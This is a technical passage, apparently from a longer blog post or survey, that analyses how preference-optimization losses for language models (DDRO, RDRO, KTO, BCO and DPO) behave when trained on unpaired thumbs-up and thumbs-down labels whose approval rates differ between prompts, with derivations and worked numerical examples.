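$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{\alpha\, p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, p^-(y \mid x)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The relative ratio has a ceiling because its denominator is always at least α times its numerator. With α at 0.5, for example, it never exceeds 2. An ordinary ratio can grow without limit, even for two bell curves of the same width whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. Yamada, Suzuki (who later worked on DDRO) and colleagues introduced the relative ratio for general statistical use in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011). They showed that the error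 in estimating how far apart two distributions are depends on the largest value their ratio can take.

If the approval rate is α on every prompt, the denominator is just $p_{\text{ref}}$. The policy's version of the ratio is then $r_\theta = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, with nothing to subtract and no way to become negative. The same logistic divergence now needs an average over approved responses and an average over responses from the reference policy. RDRO gets the second from the labelled data, by giving the approved examples weight α and the disapproved ones weight 1 − α. Collecting terms gives the loss

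$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\log(1+r_\theta) - \log r_\theta\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\bigl[\log(1+r_\theta)\bigr].$$

Since $r_\theta = e^T$, where $T = \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, the term $\log(1 + r_\theta)$ is the softplus of $T$. RDRO's loss therefore already includes the softplus that had to be added to DDRO as a patch, and the proof covers it.

The slope of the loss with respect to $T$ shows how strongly each example acts on the policy. With σ for the logistic function, $\sigma(T) = r_\theta/(1+r_\theta)$, the coefficients are

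$$\text{approved: } (1+\alpha)\,\sigma(T) - 1, \qquad \text{disapproved: } (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(T).$$

A negative coefficient means that training raises the response's probability. At the start of training, $r_\theta$ is 1 for every response, so the approved coefficient is −(1 − α)/2 and the other is +(1 − α)/2. The approved coefficient reaches zero when $r_\theta = 1/\alpha$ and is positive above that. The table compares these coefficients with those of DDRO's untransformed loss when the constant rate in both is 0.5.

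| $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ | DDRO, approved | DDRO, disapproved | RDRO, approved | RDRO, disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | −1 | 4 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| 1.9 | −1 | 19 | −0.02 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | infinite | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | undefined | undefined | +0.20 | 0.40 |

Both losses come to rest at the same policy. The good response in the example should rise from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. It supplies 80% of the thumbs-ups and 20% of the thumbs-downs, so for DDRO the forces at that point are 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, which balance. For RDRO they are about 0.06 on each side. But RDRO's coefficients never exceed 1 in size, so one disapproved response can't dominate a training step. (Takahashi and colleagues found that RDRO's gradients could still be larger than those of the stabilised DDRO. They count a method as stable if its gradients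 don't explode and its policy stays reasonably close to the reference.)

RDRO's error bound has the same shape as DDRO's, but a much smaller factor in front:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[(p_{\hat\theta} - p^+)^2\bigr]\Bigr] \le \frac{2}{\alpha\mu}\Bigl[\inf_\theta L(\theta) + 4C\bigl(\alpha R_N + (1-\alpha) R_M\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The tiny $m_+$ no longer appears, and $C$ now depends on 1/α, whereas DDRO's $C$ depends on the largest value of $p^-/p^+$. Takahashi and colleagues show that RDRO's leading factor is smaller than DDRO's whenever α is below roughly 1 − $m_+$, which is always true in practice.

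This compares two upper bounds, though, and a method can do much better than its bound. DDRO's $m_+$ seems to come from the proof more than from the method. Rearranging the definition of $g_\theta$ gives

$$p_\theta - p^+ = p^+\,\frac{(1-t)(g^* - g_\theta)}{t + (1-t)\,g_\theta},$$

and as long as $g_\theta$ isn't negative, the denominator is at least $t$. The difference is then at most (1 − $t$)/$t$ times the error in the ratio, with no $m_+$ in it. RDRO's advantage from having a ratio with a ceiling would remain.

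For long responses, the squared error can also be small even when the policy is far from $p^+$. If $p^+$ gives a response a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the policy gives it ten times as much, the squared difference is only about $10^{-58}$.

Neither improvement removes the need for a constant approval rate. RDRO's proof replaces $p^+$ with $r^*$ times $p_{\text{ref}}$, and replaces an average over the reference policy with the α-weighted average of the two labelled sets. Both steps require $p_{\text{ref}}$ to equal α$p^+$ + (1 − α)$p^-$ on every prompt. If some prompts have an approval rate other than α, the theorem doesn't apply, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

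### The two jobs of α

Yamada and colleagues use α only as a smoothing parameter. The statistician has samples from two distributions and chooses how to mix them, so any α from 0 up to 1 defines a valid ratio. A larger α makes the ratio smoother and easier to estimate, but also makes the two distributions look more alike.

In RDRO, α also represents the share of the reference policy's responses that users approve of. A developer who raises α above the true share to make training gentler is therefore also assuming that users approve more often than they do. Raising α from 0.39 to 0.6, for example, lowers the ceiling on $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ from 2.56 to 1.67 and shrinks the initial coefficients from about 0.31 to 0.2. If a benchmark score changes when α does, the cause could be a more accurate approval rate, a tighter limit on the ratio or smaller training steps.

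When α is correct for a prompt, the ceiling does no harm, because the probability of a response that every user approves of should rise by a factor of exactly 1/α. When α is too high, the ceiling can be lower than the correct increase. The better bug fix in the earlier table is four times as common among approved responses as among all responses to that prompt, so its probability should quadruple. With α at 0.5, an approved example stops raising that probability once it has doubled.

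The constant $t$ serves the same two purposes in DDRO as in RDRO, but DDRO has a hard limit where RDRO has a gradual reversal. Higuchi and Suzuki don't report the value of $t$ they used in their experiments. Takahashi and colleagues recommend the pooled rate.

### The assumption about prompts

The averages in both losses run over prompts as well as responses, which is where Takahashi and colleagues' other assumption comes in, that the approved and disapproved datasets have the same prompt distribution. Without it, the ratio that DDRO's classifier would learn from the data is

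$$\frac{p(x,y \mid -)}{p(x,y \mid +)} = \frac{p(x \mid -)}{p(x \mid +)} \times \frac{p^-(y \mid x)}{p^+(y \mid x)}.$$

In the log with equal numbers of poem and bug labels, the bug prompt supplies 80% of the thumbs-downs and 20% of the thumbs-ups, so the extra factor is 4 for the bug prompt and 1/4 for the poem prompt. The factor multiplies the ratio for every response to a prompt, good or bad, and measures how hard the prompt is.

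This assumption is equivalent to a constant approval rate only when the data is a log of the model's own responses and every response gets a label. In other data, either can hold without the other. For example, splitting pairs into single examples makes the prompt distributions match, even if users would approve a much larger share of the reference policy's poems than of its bug fixes.

Selective clicking has the opposite effect. If users approve of poems and bug fixes equally often, but dissatisfied users click more readily on bug fixes, bug prompts are overrepresented among the thumbs-downs even though the approval rate is constant. The pooled rate is also too low for both kinds of prompt, so a developer who sets α by counting labels gets the wrong value, even though a correct constant exists.

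Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the constant rate is a limitation and propose replacing α with a function α(x), which a small model would estimate from the prompt. With accurate estimates, each prompt would have the right limit on how far the policy can move. But α(x) would correct only the mixture formula. The thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs would still come from different mixes of prompts, so the developer would also have to reweight the examples.

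## What the trained model learns when the rate is not constant

The DDRO and RDRO losses are simple enough that we can work out where each has its minimum when approval rates differ between prompts. Suppose that the log contains the reference policy's own responses, that every response has a label, and that the developer sets α to the pooled approval rate.

### The best ratio for one response

A response $y$ to prompt $x$ makes up a share $p(x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ of the whole log. Its share of the thumbs-up set is $a(x,y)/\alpha$ times that, and its share of the thumbs-down set is $(1-a(x,y))/(1-\alpha)$ times that. Put these shares into Takahashi and colleagues' loss, write $a$ for $a(x,y)$ and $r$ for $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, and leave out the common factor. The response then contributes

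$$\frac{a}{\alpha}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\log(1+r) - \log r\bigr] + (1-a)\log(1+r) = \Bigl(1+\frac{a}{\alpha}\Bigr)\log(1+r) - \frac{a}{\alpha}\log r.$$

The slope of this expression in $r$ is

$$\frac{1+a/\alpha}{1+r} - \frac{a/\alpha}{r} = \frac{r - a/\alpha}{r(1+r)},$$

which is zero at $r = a/\alpha$. The correct ratio, $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$, is $a/\pi(x)$. So the best ratio for each response taken alone is the correct one multiplied by $\pi(x)/\alpha$, a factor that depends only on the prompt.

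α is the right constant for a raw log in the sense that mixing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down sets with weights α and 1 − α gives back exactly that log. But easy prompts are overrepresented in the thumbs-up set, and the loss compares that set with the whole log, including how often each prompt appears. A prompt $x$ is $\pi(x)/\alpha$ times as common in the thumbs-up set as in the log.

DDRO has the same optimum for a single response. Its classifier does best when its odds of disapproval, $g$, equal the response's share of the thumbs-down set divided by its share of the thumbs-up set:

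$$g = \frac{(1-a)/(1-\alpha)}{a/\alpha}.$$

Higuchi and Suzuki define the policy's version of $g$ so that $1/r = t + (1-t)g$. With $t = \alpha$, this gives $1/r = \alpha + \alpha(1-a)/a = \alpha/a$, so again $r = a/\alpha$.

No language model can reach this optimum on every response. If each response had probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)/\alpha$, the probabilities of all responses to a prompt would sum to $\pi(x)/\alpha$, which is above 1 on easy prompts and below 1 on hard ones. A model's probabilities always sum to 1, so training can only reach the best ratios that satisfy this constraint.

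If the constraint only rescaled all the ratios by the same factor, there would be no error, because dividing $a/\alpha$ by $\pi(x)/\alpha$ gives the correct $a/\pi(x)$. This is what happens in plain imitation of the thumbs-ups, where the loss contains only the $\log r$ term and the best $r$ under the constraint is proportional to $a$. RDRO's loss also contains a $\log(1+r)$ term, so its best $r$ is not proportional to $a$.

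### Two prompts with two responses each

Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt appear equally often in a log, and the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often to each. On the easy prompt, users approve of A 90% of the time and B 70% of the time. On the hard prompt, they approve of A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. The approval rate is therefore 0.8 for the easy prompt and 0.2 for the hard prompt, and the pooled rate α is 0.5.

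The correct probability of A is its share of the approved responses, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625 on the easy prompt and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 on the hard one. The same 20-point lead in approval rate gives A a larger share when approval rates are lower.

For each response taken alone, RDRO's best ratio is $a/0.5$, which gives 1.8 and 1.4 on the easy prompt and 0.6 and 0.2 on the hard one. A and B each have a reference probability of one half, so these ratios give total probabilities of 1.6 on the easy prompt and 0.4 on the hard one.

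The constraint is now $r_A + r_B = 2$. At the minimum, moving a little probability from B to A must leave the loss unchanged, so the slopes for the two responses are equal:

$$\frac{r_A - a_A/\alpha}{r_A(1+r_A)} = \frac{r_B - a_B/\alpha}{r_B(1+r_B)}.$$

On the easy prompt, the solution is $r_A = 1.106$ and $r_B = 0.894$, where both slopes are about −0.298. Halving $r_A$ gives A's probability, 0.553, which is slightly below the correct 0.5625. On the hard prompt, the solution is $r_A = 1.711$ and $r_B = 0.289$, where both slopes are about 0.24. A's probability is then 0.855 instead of 0.75, so the model gives A almost six times as often as B instead of three times as often.

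The error on the hard prompt is large because the two best ratios account for only 0.4 of the total probability, and the remaining 0.6 must still be assigned. For B, the slope reaches 0.24 soon after its ratio passes its optimum of 0.2. For A, the slope peaks at 0.24 and then falls, so adding more probability to A raises the loss by less and less. Nearly all of the remaining probability therefore goes to A.

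This is an error relative to $p^+$, the target of both methods, but it need not lower approval. The model still favours the better response on both prompts. On the hard prompt, 27.1% of its responses would earn approval, compared with 25% for a model that matched $p^+$ exactly. The problem is that the strength of the training now varies with the difficulty of the prompt in a way that nobody chose.

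### Separating the two errors

Now suppose the developer balances the prompts, so that each makes up half of the thumbs-ups and half of the thumbs-downs, and leaves α at 0.5. In this example, a reweighting proposed by Jung and colleagues would have the same effect on each prompt as this balancing. It multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by the prompt's share of the thumbs-ups divided by its share of the thumbs-downs. Before balancing, this ratio is 4 for the easy prompt and 1/4 for the hard one.

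With balanced prompts, the best ratio for a response taken alone is the relative ratio, $p^+$ divided by the α-weighted mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$. This mixture matches $p_{\text{ref}}$ only if α is the prompt's own approval rate. On the easy prompt, A makes up 56.25% of the approved responses and 25% of the disapproved ones, so it makes up 40.6% of an equal mixture, but the reference policy produces it 50% of the time. The smaller denominator makes the best ratio 1.385 instead of 1.125. On the hard prompt, A makes up 75% of the approved responses and 43.75% of the disapproved ones, or 59.4% of an equal mixture, so the best ratio is 1.263 instead of 1.5.

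The total probabilities are now 1.061 and 0.939, so the constraint requires a much smaller adjustment. Write $u$ for $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ and $m$ for the mixture divided by $p_{\text{ref}}$. The slope for each response is $(mr - u)/(r(1+r))$. On the easy prompt, $u$ and $m$ are 1.125 and 0.8125 for A and 0.875 and 1.1875 for B. Setting the slopes equal gives $r_A = 1.290$ and a probability of 0.645 for A. On the hard prompt, $u$ and $m$ are 1.5 and 1.1875 for A and 0.5 and 0.8125 for B, which gives $r_A = 1.344$ and a probability of 0.672.

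So balancing the prompts has reversed the bias instead of removing it. A is now too likely on the easy prompt and not likely enough on the hard one.

The remaining combination keeps the raw log but replaces α in the loss with each prompt's own approval rate. The same calculation gives 0.523 and 0.909.

| Prompts in the two sets | Rate in the loss | A on the easy prompt | A on the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
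| Balanced | Each prompt's own | 0.5625 (correct) | 0.75 (correct) |
| Balanced | Pooled, 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.672 |
| Raw log | Each prompt's own | 0.523 | 0.909 |
| Raw log | Pooled, 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.855 |

A constant rate therefore causes two errors. The unequal make-up of the two sets, by itself, lowers A's probability by 0.039 on the easy prompt and raises it by 0.159 on the hard one. The wrong mixture weight, by itself, raises A's probability by 0.082 on the easy prompt and lowers it by 0.078 on the hard one. In this example the two errors have opposite effects on both prompts, but the effects don't add up to the total error.

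This makes RDRO hard to fix one step at a time. If we kept the raw log and only replaced α with each prompt's own rate, the result would be worse on both prompts, even with perfect estimates of those rates. Balancing alone reduces the error on the hard prompt from 0.105 to 0.078 but increases it on the easy prompt from 0.010 to 0.082.

DDRO gives different answers, although its optimum for a single response is the same. With $t$ = 0.5, its untransformed loss is −log $r$ on an approved response and −log(2 − $r$) on a disapproved one, apart from constants. Since $r_A + r_B = 2$, 2 − $r_A$ is $r_B$, so a thumbs-down for A has the same effect as a thumbs-up for B. On the easy prompt, the evidence for A is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the evidence for B is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. On the hard prompt, it is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 for A and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for B. DDRO therefore gives A a probability of 0.6 on each prompt.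 Balancing raises both to 0.656.

So on the same raw log, RDRO pushes too hard on the hard prompt and DDRO doesn't push hard enough. I don't think any rule like "assuming a constant rate pushes too weakly on hard prompts" holds in general, because the direction of the error depends on the loss as well as the data.

### Many possible responses

With only two responses, probability taken from one must go to the other. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, which makes the probability taken away on hard prompts a bigger problem.

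If the hard prompt also has a response C, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand samples and every user dislikes, C has a probability of about 0.6 at the minimum of RDRO's loss on the raw log. A and B stay close to 0.3 and 0.1. This happens because raising C's ratio increases the loss by only C's share of the log times roughly the logarithm of the ratio. Raising it 600-fold adds 0.001 × log 600, or about 0.006, whereas giving the spare probability to A and B, as in the two-response solution, adds about 0.11.

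The bias causes this. It doesn't happen on the easy prompt, where the best ratios already add up to more than 1, or when both errors have been corrected and the ratios add up to exactly 1. Ordinary training probably wouldn't find this minimum, since it starts from the reference policy and its first steps raise A and lower C. The global minimum of the loss is therefore a poor guide to what a real model learns on a hard prompt.

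The mechanics of training also move probability in another direction. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Ren and Sutherland that when training pushes down an already unlikely response, most of the freed probability goes to whichever response is currently most likely. Even the response that training is meant to promote can lose probability. This also happens in simple multiclass logistic regression, so it isn't specific to large networks. The effect is a reasonable concern on the hard prompt, where four fifths of the labels are thumbs-downs. RDRO limits it somewhat, because it pushes a disapproved response down less as that response becomes less likely.

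Limited data also leaves open where some of the model's probability goes. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the loss if it gives the rejected responses no probability and the preferred ones any positive amount, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Increasing β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

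RDRO has a similar gap when a prompt occurs only once, with one labeled response. If the label is a thumbs-down, the loss is smallest when the response has zero probability, whatever the probabilities of the other responses. If it is a thumbs-up, the loss is smallest when the response has 1/α times its reference probability. With α at 0.5, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ should rise to $2 \times 10^{-30}$, and the other responses are again unrestricted. The ratio $a(x,y)/\alpha$ doesn't appear, because a single label is either 0 or 1. It can emerge only if the model generalizes from one response or prompt to similar ones.

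### Shared parameters

In the example, training could choose the probability of A separately for each prompt. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, which can hide the bias. Suppose the model can't distinguish the easy prompt from the hard one and must give A the same probability on both. The average approval is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the best ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. These satisfy the constraint exactly, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6, which is A's share of all the thumbs-ups in the log. α is the correct approval rate for a model that treats all prompts alike, so the bias appears only as the model learns to distinguish hard prompts from easy ones.

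A model in between can make errors on one prompt because of another. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) shows this in a closely related problem. Noise contrastive estimation trains a model to distinguish real outputs from random ones. The version with a binary classifier is consistent if the constant that normalises the model's scores is the same for every input, but it can fail if the constant varies. The paper's counterexample also has two inputs and two outputs, but three of the four scores share a parameter. One output has a true probability of 25% on the first input, and the classifier version estimates 30%, even with unlimited data. A version that ranks a real output against random ones for the same input estimates the probability correctly, because the constant cancels.

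In Ma and Collins's experiments, however, the classifier version did better than the ranking version on a standard collection of English text when neither had extra regularisation. For the smallest network, with 1,600 random words per example, the classifier version had a perplexity of 104.8, against 110.6 for the ranking version. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) They suggest that the network was flexible enough to make the normalising constant roughly the same for every input.

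This reassurance doesn't apply to RDRO or DDRO. Ma and Collins's network could absorb a factor that varied with the input because its scores didn't have to sum to any particular value. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1 on every prompt, so no matter how large the language model is, the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ can't absorb the factor $\pi(x)/\alpha$ unless the developer adds a separate term for it.

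### Stopping early

Developers rarely train until the loss reaches its minimum. Takahashi and colleagues made one pass through their data at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. For the larger dataset, with 15,732 examples and 128 examples per step, that comes to about 123 steps. Higuchi and Suzuki also made one pass at that learning rate. These models may have stopped well short of any biased optimum.

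The first step is free of one kind of bias. Every ratio is 1 at the start, so RDRO's first step, averaged over a raw log, changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to (label − α), where the label is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. DDRO's untransformed loss gives the same step, apart from the overall scale. This is a standard update in reinforcement learning, the reward minus a *baseline*, which here is α. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) explains that a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because raising the scores of all the responses to a prompt by the same amount has no effect on their probabilities. A poor baseline only makes the updates noisier, and the ideal one is the prompt's average reward, which here is π(x).

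So at the first step, α does not interfere with raising average approval, but the step still differs from that of a fully corrected RDRO. In the example, A is 10 points above the average approval on both prompts, and the raw log pushes equally on both. The corrected loss would push four times as hard on the hard prompt, because it divides by π(x). Early in training, the raw log therefore gives the hard prompt too little emphasis relative to the easy one, but at the minimum it makes A far too likely on the hard prompt. A developer could see either error in the same model, depending on when training stopped.

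If another model wrote the responses, as in the public datasets in these experiments, the wrong baseline no longer cancels out. On a prompt with an approval rate of 0.2 and α at 0.5, the average of (label − α) is −0.3, so training lowers the probability of the logged responses as a group, including some that users liked. On a prompt with a rate of 0.8, it raises their probability as a group, including some that users disliked.

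## Reference points shared across prompts, and reference points for each prompt

KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO, Jung et al.) both compare a response's implicit reward with a reference point shared across many prompts. KTO's loss doesn't include approval rates for individual prompts, and BCO's loss uses an estimate of each prompt's odds of a thumbs-up only to weight the thumbs-downs. Differences in approval rate between prompts can still affect the trained model.

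### KTO's value function

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments. Their formula made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out for large gains and losses. With $r_\theta$ for the implicit reward and $z$ for the reference point, the value of a response is

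$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\,\sigma(r_\theta - z) & \text{if the user approved,}\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma(z - r_\theta) & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of λ − $v$, where λ is the weight for the response's label, so training pushes approved responses above $z$ and disapproved ones below it. KTO is still in use. In *Bathys* (2026), which describes the training of AI search agents, KTO gave a stronger and more stable model than DPO on the same pool of data.

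In theory, each prompt has its own $z$, equal to β times the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies on that prompt. This is the average implicit reward of the model's current responses. Estimating it properly would require sampling new responses throughout training, which is slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. A request for a poem might be paired with a bug fix. KTO averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as $z$ for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues mismatch the pairs because the labelled responses are often unusually good or bad, which would distort the average, but they acknowledge that the estimate is still biased.

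Sharing $z$ has a fairly mild effect. An example influences the model most when its reward equals $z$, and its influence falls slowly as the reward moves away from $z$ in either direction. If a prompt's own reference point is 1.0 but the batch estimate is 0.2, a response with a reward of 1.0 still has 86% of the influence it should have. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that removing $z$ lowered scores by 4.0 points on a test of mathematical word problems and 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. That comparison shows that a shared reference point is better than none, but it doesn't test a separate one for each prompt.

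### What the class weights correct

The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ matter more here. For a response with approval probability $a$, the part of the average loss that depends on its reward is

$$\bigl[\lambda_-(1-a) - \lambda_+ a\bigr]\,\sigma(r_\theta - z).$$

If $a$ is above $\lambda_-/(\lambda_+ + \lambda_-)$, the bracket is negative, so the loss keeps falling however high the reward gets. If $a$ is below this threshold, the loss keeps falling as the reward drops. The threshold doesn't depend on the prompt or on $z$, so computing the exact KL divergence for each prompt wouldn't change it.

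Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_+ n_+/(\lambda_- n_-)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of approved and disapproved examples. When the ratio is 1, the threshold is $n_+/(n_+ + n_-)$, which is the pooled rate α. Weighting the classes to correct for imbalance therefore gives the same constant that DDRO and RDRO use. A higher ratio lowers the threshold, but by the same amount for poems and bug fixes.

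KTO produced a better model than DPO even after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the approved responses from paired data and adjusted the weights. But they discarded responses at random, and each prompt began with one approved and one disapproved response, so the expected ratio of approvals to disapprovals fell equally on every prompt, from 1:1 to as low as 1:10. A single pair of weights can correct this kind of imbalance.

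KTO can settle on very different policies for two prompts even when one response has the same lead in approval on both. In the earlier example, users approve of responses A and B 90% and 70% of the time on an easy prompt, and 30% and 10% of the time on a hard one. The reference policy gives A and B equally often. With equal weights, the threshold is 0.5. Both responses to the easy prompt are above it, so the loss would fall if both became more likely, but their probabilities must sum to 1. With β = 0.1, training settles when A has a probability of about 67%. On the hard prompt, both responses are below the threshold. Lowering B's probability reduces the loss more than lowering A's does, and any probability taken from B goes to A, so A's probability rises towards 100%.

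Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding an amount $h(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the predicted preferences between pairs, but does change the KTO values if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges (72.9% against 62.1% wins over a standard set of responses) than with GPT-4 as the judge (65.2% against 60.0%). Perhaps people care about something that comparisons between pairs don't capture. But in a log with varying approval rates, the same property lets a prompt's difficulty influence training, even though difficulty has no bearing on which response is best.

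### BCO's classifier and its single shift

BCO trains a classifier to predict whether a response received a thumbs-up, and uses the implicit reward as the classifier's log-odds. Jung and colleagues justify this by comparing it with DPO. For an approved response with reward $r_w$ and a disapproved response to the same prompt with reward $r_l$, they show that

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

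The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the ordinary classifier loss. The inequality holds because $(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})$ equals $1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}$ plus two positive terms, $e^{-r_w}$ and $e^{r_l}$. Lowering the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier needs only one label at a time.

The two extra terms measure how loose the bound is. Subtracting a shift δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged and turns the extra terms into $e^{-(r_w-\delta)} + e^{r_l-\delta}$, which is smallest when δ is halfway between $r_w$ and $r_l$. The best shift therefore differs from pair to pair. These midpoints can't be calculated from unpaired data, so BCO uses one δ for all examples, halfway between the average reward of approved examples and the average reward of disapproved ones. It keeps a moving average so that δ changes smoothly.

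Suppose a pair of poems has rewards of 3 and 1, and a pair of bug fixes has rewards of 1 and −1. The DPO loss is 0.13 for each pair. With δ = 0, the classifier loss is 1.36 for the poems and 0.63 for the bug fixes. Setting δ to 2 swaps these losses, and setting it to 1 makes both 0.82. Both losses can be 0.63 only if each pair has its own δ, which is 2 for the poems and 0 for the bug fixes.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, note that a joint estimate of δ can also drift towards the typical reward of one label when that label is much more common than the other. They keep a separate moving average for each label and set δ to the midpoint. This steadies δ when the labels are unbalanced, but all prompts still share one δ.

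### What a classifier learns from a raw log

With unlimited data and no restrictions, a classifier trained on equally weighted sets of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs learns the log of the ratio between the two distributions. Each distribution covers prompts as well as responses. Substituting the earlier formulas for $p(x \mid +)$ and $p(x \mid -)$ gives

$$\log\frac{p(x,y \mid +)}{p(x,y \mid -)} = \log\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} - \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

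The first term compares responses to the same prompt and is the part that helps the model choose between them. The last term is the same everywhere, so δ can absorb it. The middle term is the log-odds of approval for the prompt, which is +1.39 at a rate of 0.8 and −1.39 at a rate of 0.2. Any single δ leaves a gap of 2.77 between the two prompts. (BCO's weights on the thumbs-downs remove the middle term if they are accurate.)

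For an ordinary classifier, the middle term isn't an error. The first two terms sum to $\log[a(x,y)/(1-a(x,y))]$, the log-odds that a user approves of this response to this prompt, and a good predictor of approval should give lower odds to bug fixes than to poems. But BCO's classifier has to express its odds through the policy. With β = 0.1, adding 1.39 to the reward of every response to the poem prompt would make each one $4^{10}$, or about a million, times more likely, which is impossible because the probabilities have to sum to one.

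In a finite log, however, the model can come closer to doing this than the formula implies. A logged poem with a probability of $10^{-30}$ can become a million times more likely. The classifier loss can therefore fall if the policy makes the logged poems more likely as a group, taking probability from unlogged responses, and makes the logged bug fixes less likely as a group, giving probability to unlogged responses. This fits the difficulty of the prompts without teaching the model which poem or bug fix is better.

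### Why the term cancels in pairs

Subtract the log-odds of one response from those of another response to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{a(x,y_1)}{1-a(x,y_1)} - \log\frac{a(x,y_2)}{1-a(x,y_2)} = \log\frac{p^+(y_1 \mid x)}{p^-(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{p^+(y_2 \mid x)}{p^-(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The term in π(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. DPO trains only on such differences, so it needs neither a reference point nor an approval rate.

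Suppose users of the two example prompts rate both A and B, and a developer keeps only the cases where exactly one gets a thumbs-up. On the easy prompt, the odds that the approved response is A are (0.9 × 0.3) to (0.7 × 0.1), or 3.86 to 1. On the hard prompt they are (0.3 × 0.9) to (0.1 × 0.7), the same ratio. DPO therefore learns the same policy on both prompts.

The table compares where training with each loss converges when β = 0.1. The BCO entries omit the reweighting by prompt and use BCO's rule for δ.

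| Training method | A on the easy prompt | A on the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | 67% | nearly 100% |
| BCO, one δ | 82% | nearly 100% |
| Classifier with a separate shift for each prompt | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| DPO on pairs | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The values near 100% come from the small β, which turns a modest difference in reward into a large difference in probability. DDRO and RDRO target $p^+$, a much less extreme policy, so these numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The useful comparison is between the two columns, which agree for pairs and for separate shifts but not for a shared reference point.

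*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives some evidence for classifiers trained on single labels. Across more than 12,000 runs, these classifiers generally gave better rewards than Bradley-Terry models trained on the same comparisons, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers even got better results when the annotator compared responses to different prompts, where the difficulty of the prompts could affect the labels.

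This is good evidence that a classifier can rank responses well without a correction for each prompt. But Sun and colleagues tested their rewards by generating 500 responses to a prompt and choosing the one with the highest score. An error that adds the same amount to all 500 scores can't change the choice. Their classifiers were also separate from the language model, and could give every response to a prompt a high score without violating any constraint, which BCO's implicit reward can't do.

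### Why fresh responses remove the bias

A prompt's approval rate would not bias training at all, on average, if users always rated responses from the current version of the model. The standard way to train on such responses is *policy gradient*, which adjusts the model in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[(R - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is the reward, which could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $b(x)$ is a baseline. The gradient of the log-probability, called the *score function*, points in the direction that makes a response more likely. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, go through the usual proof that the baseline has no average effect. Its contribution is $b(x)$ times the average score, and

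$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The same proof holds even if the approval rate is wrong on every prompt, as long as the error depends only on the prompt. A constant can therefore replace an estimate of π(x).

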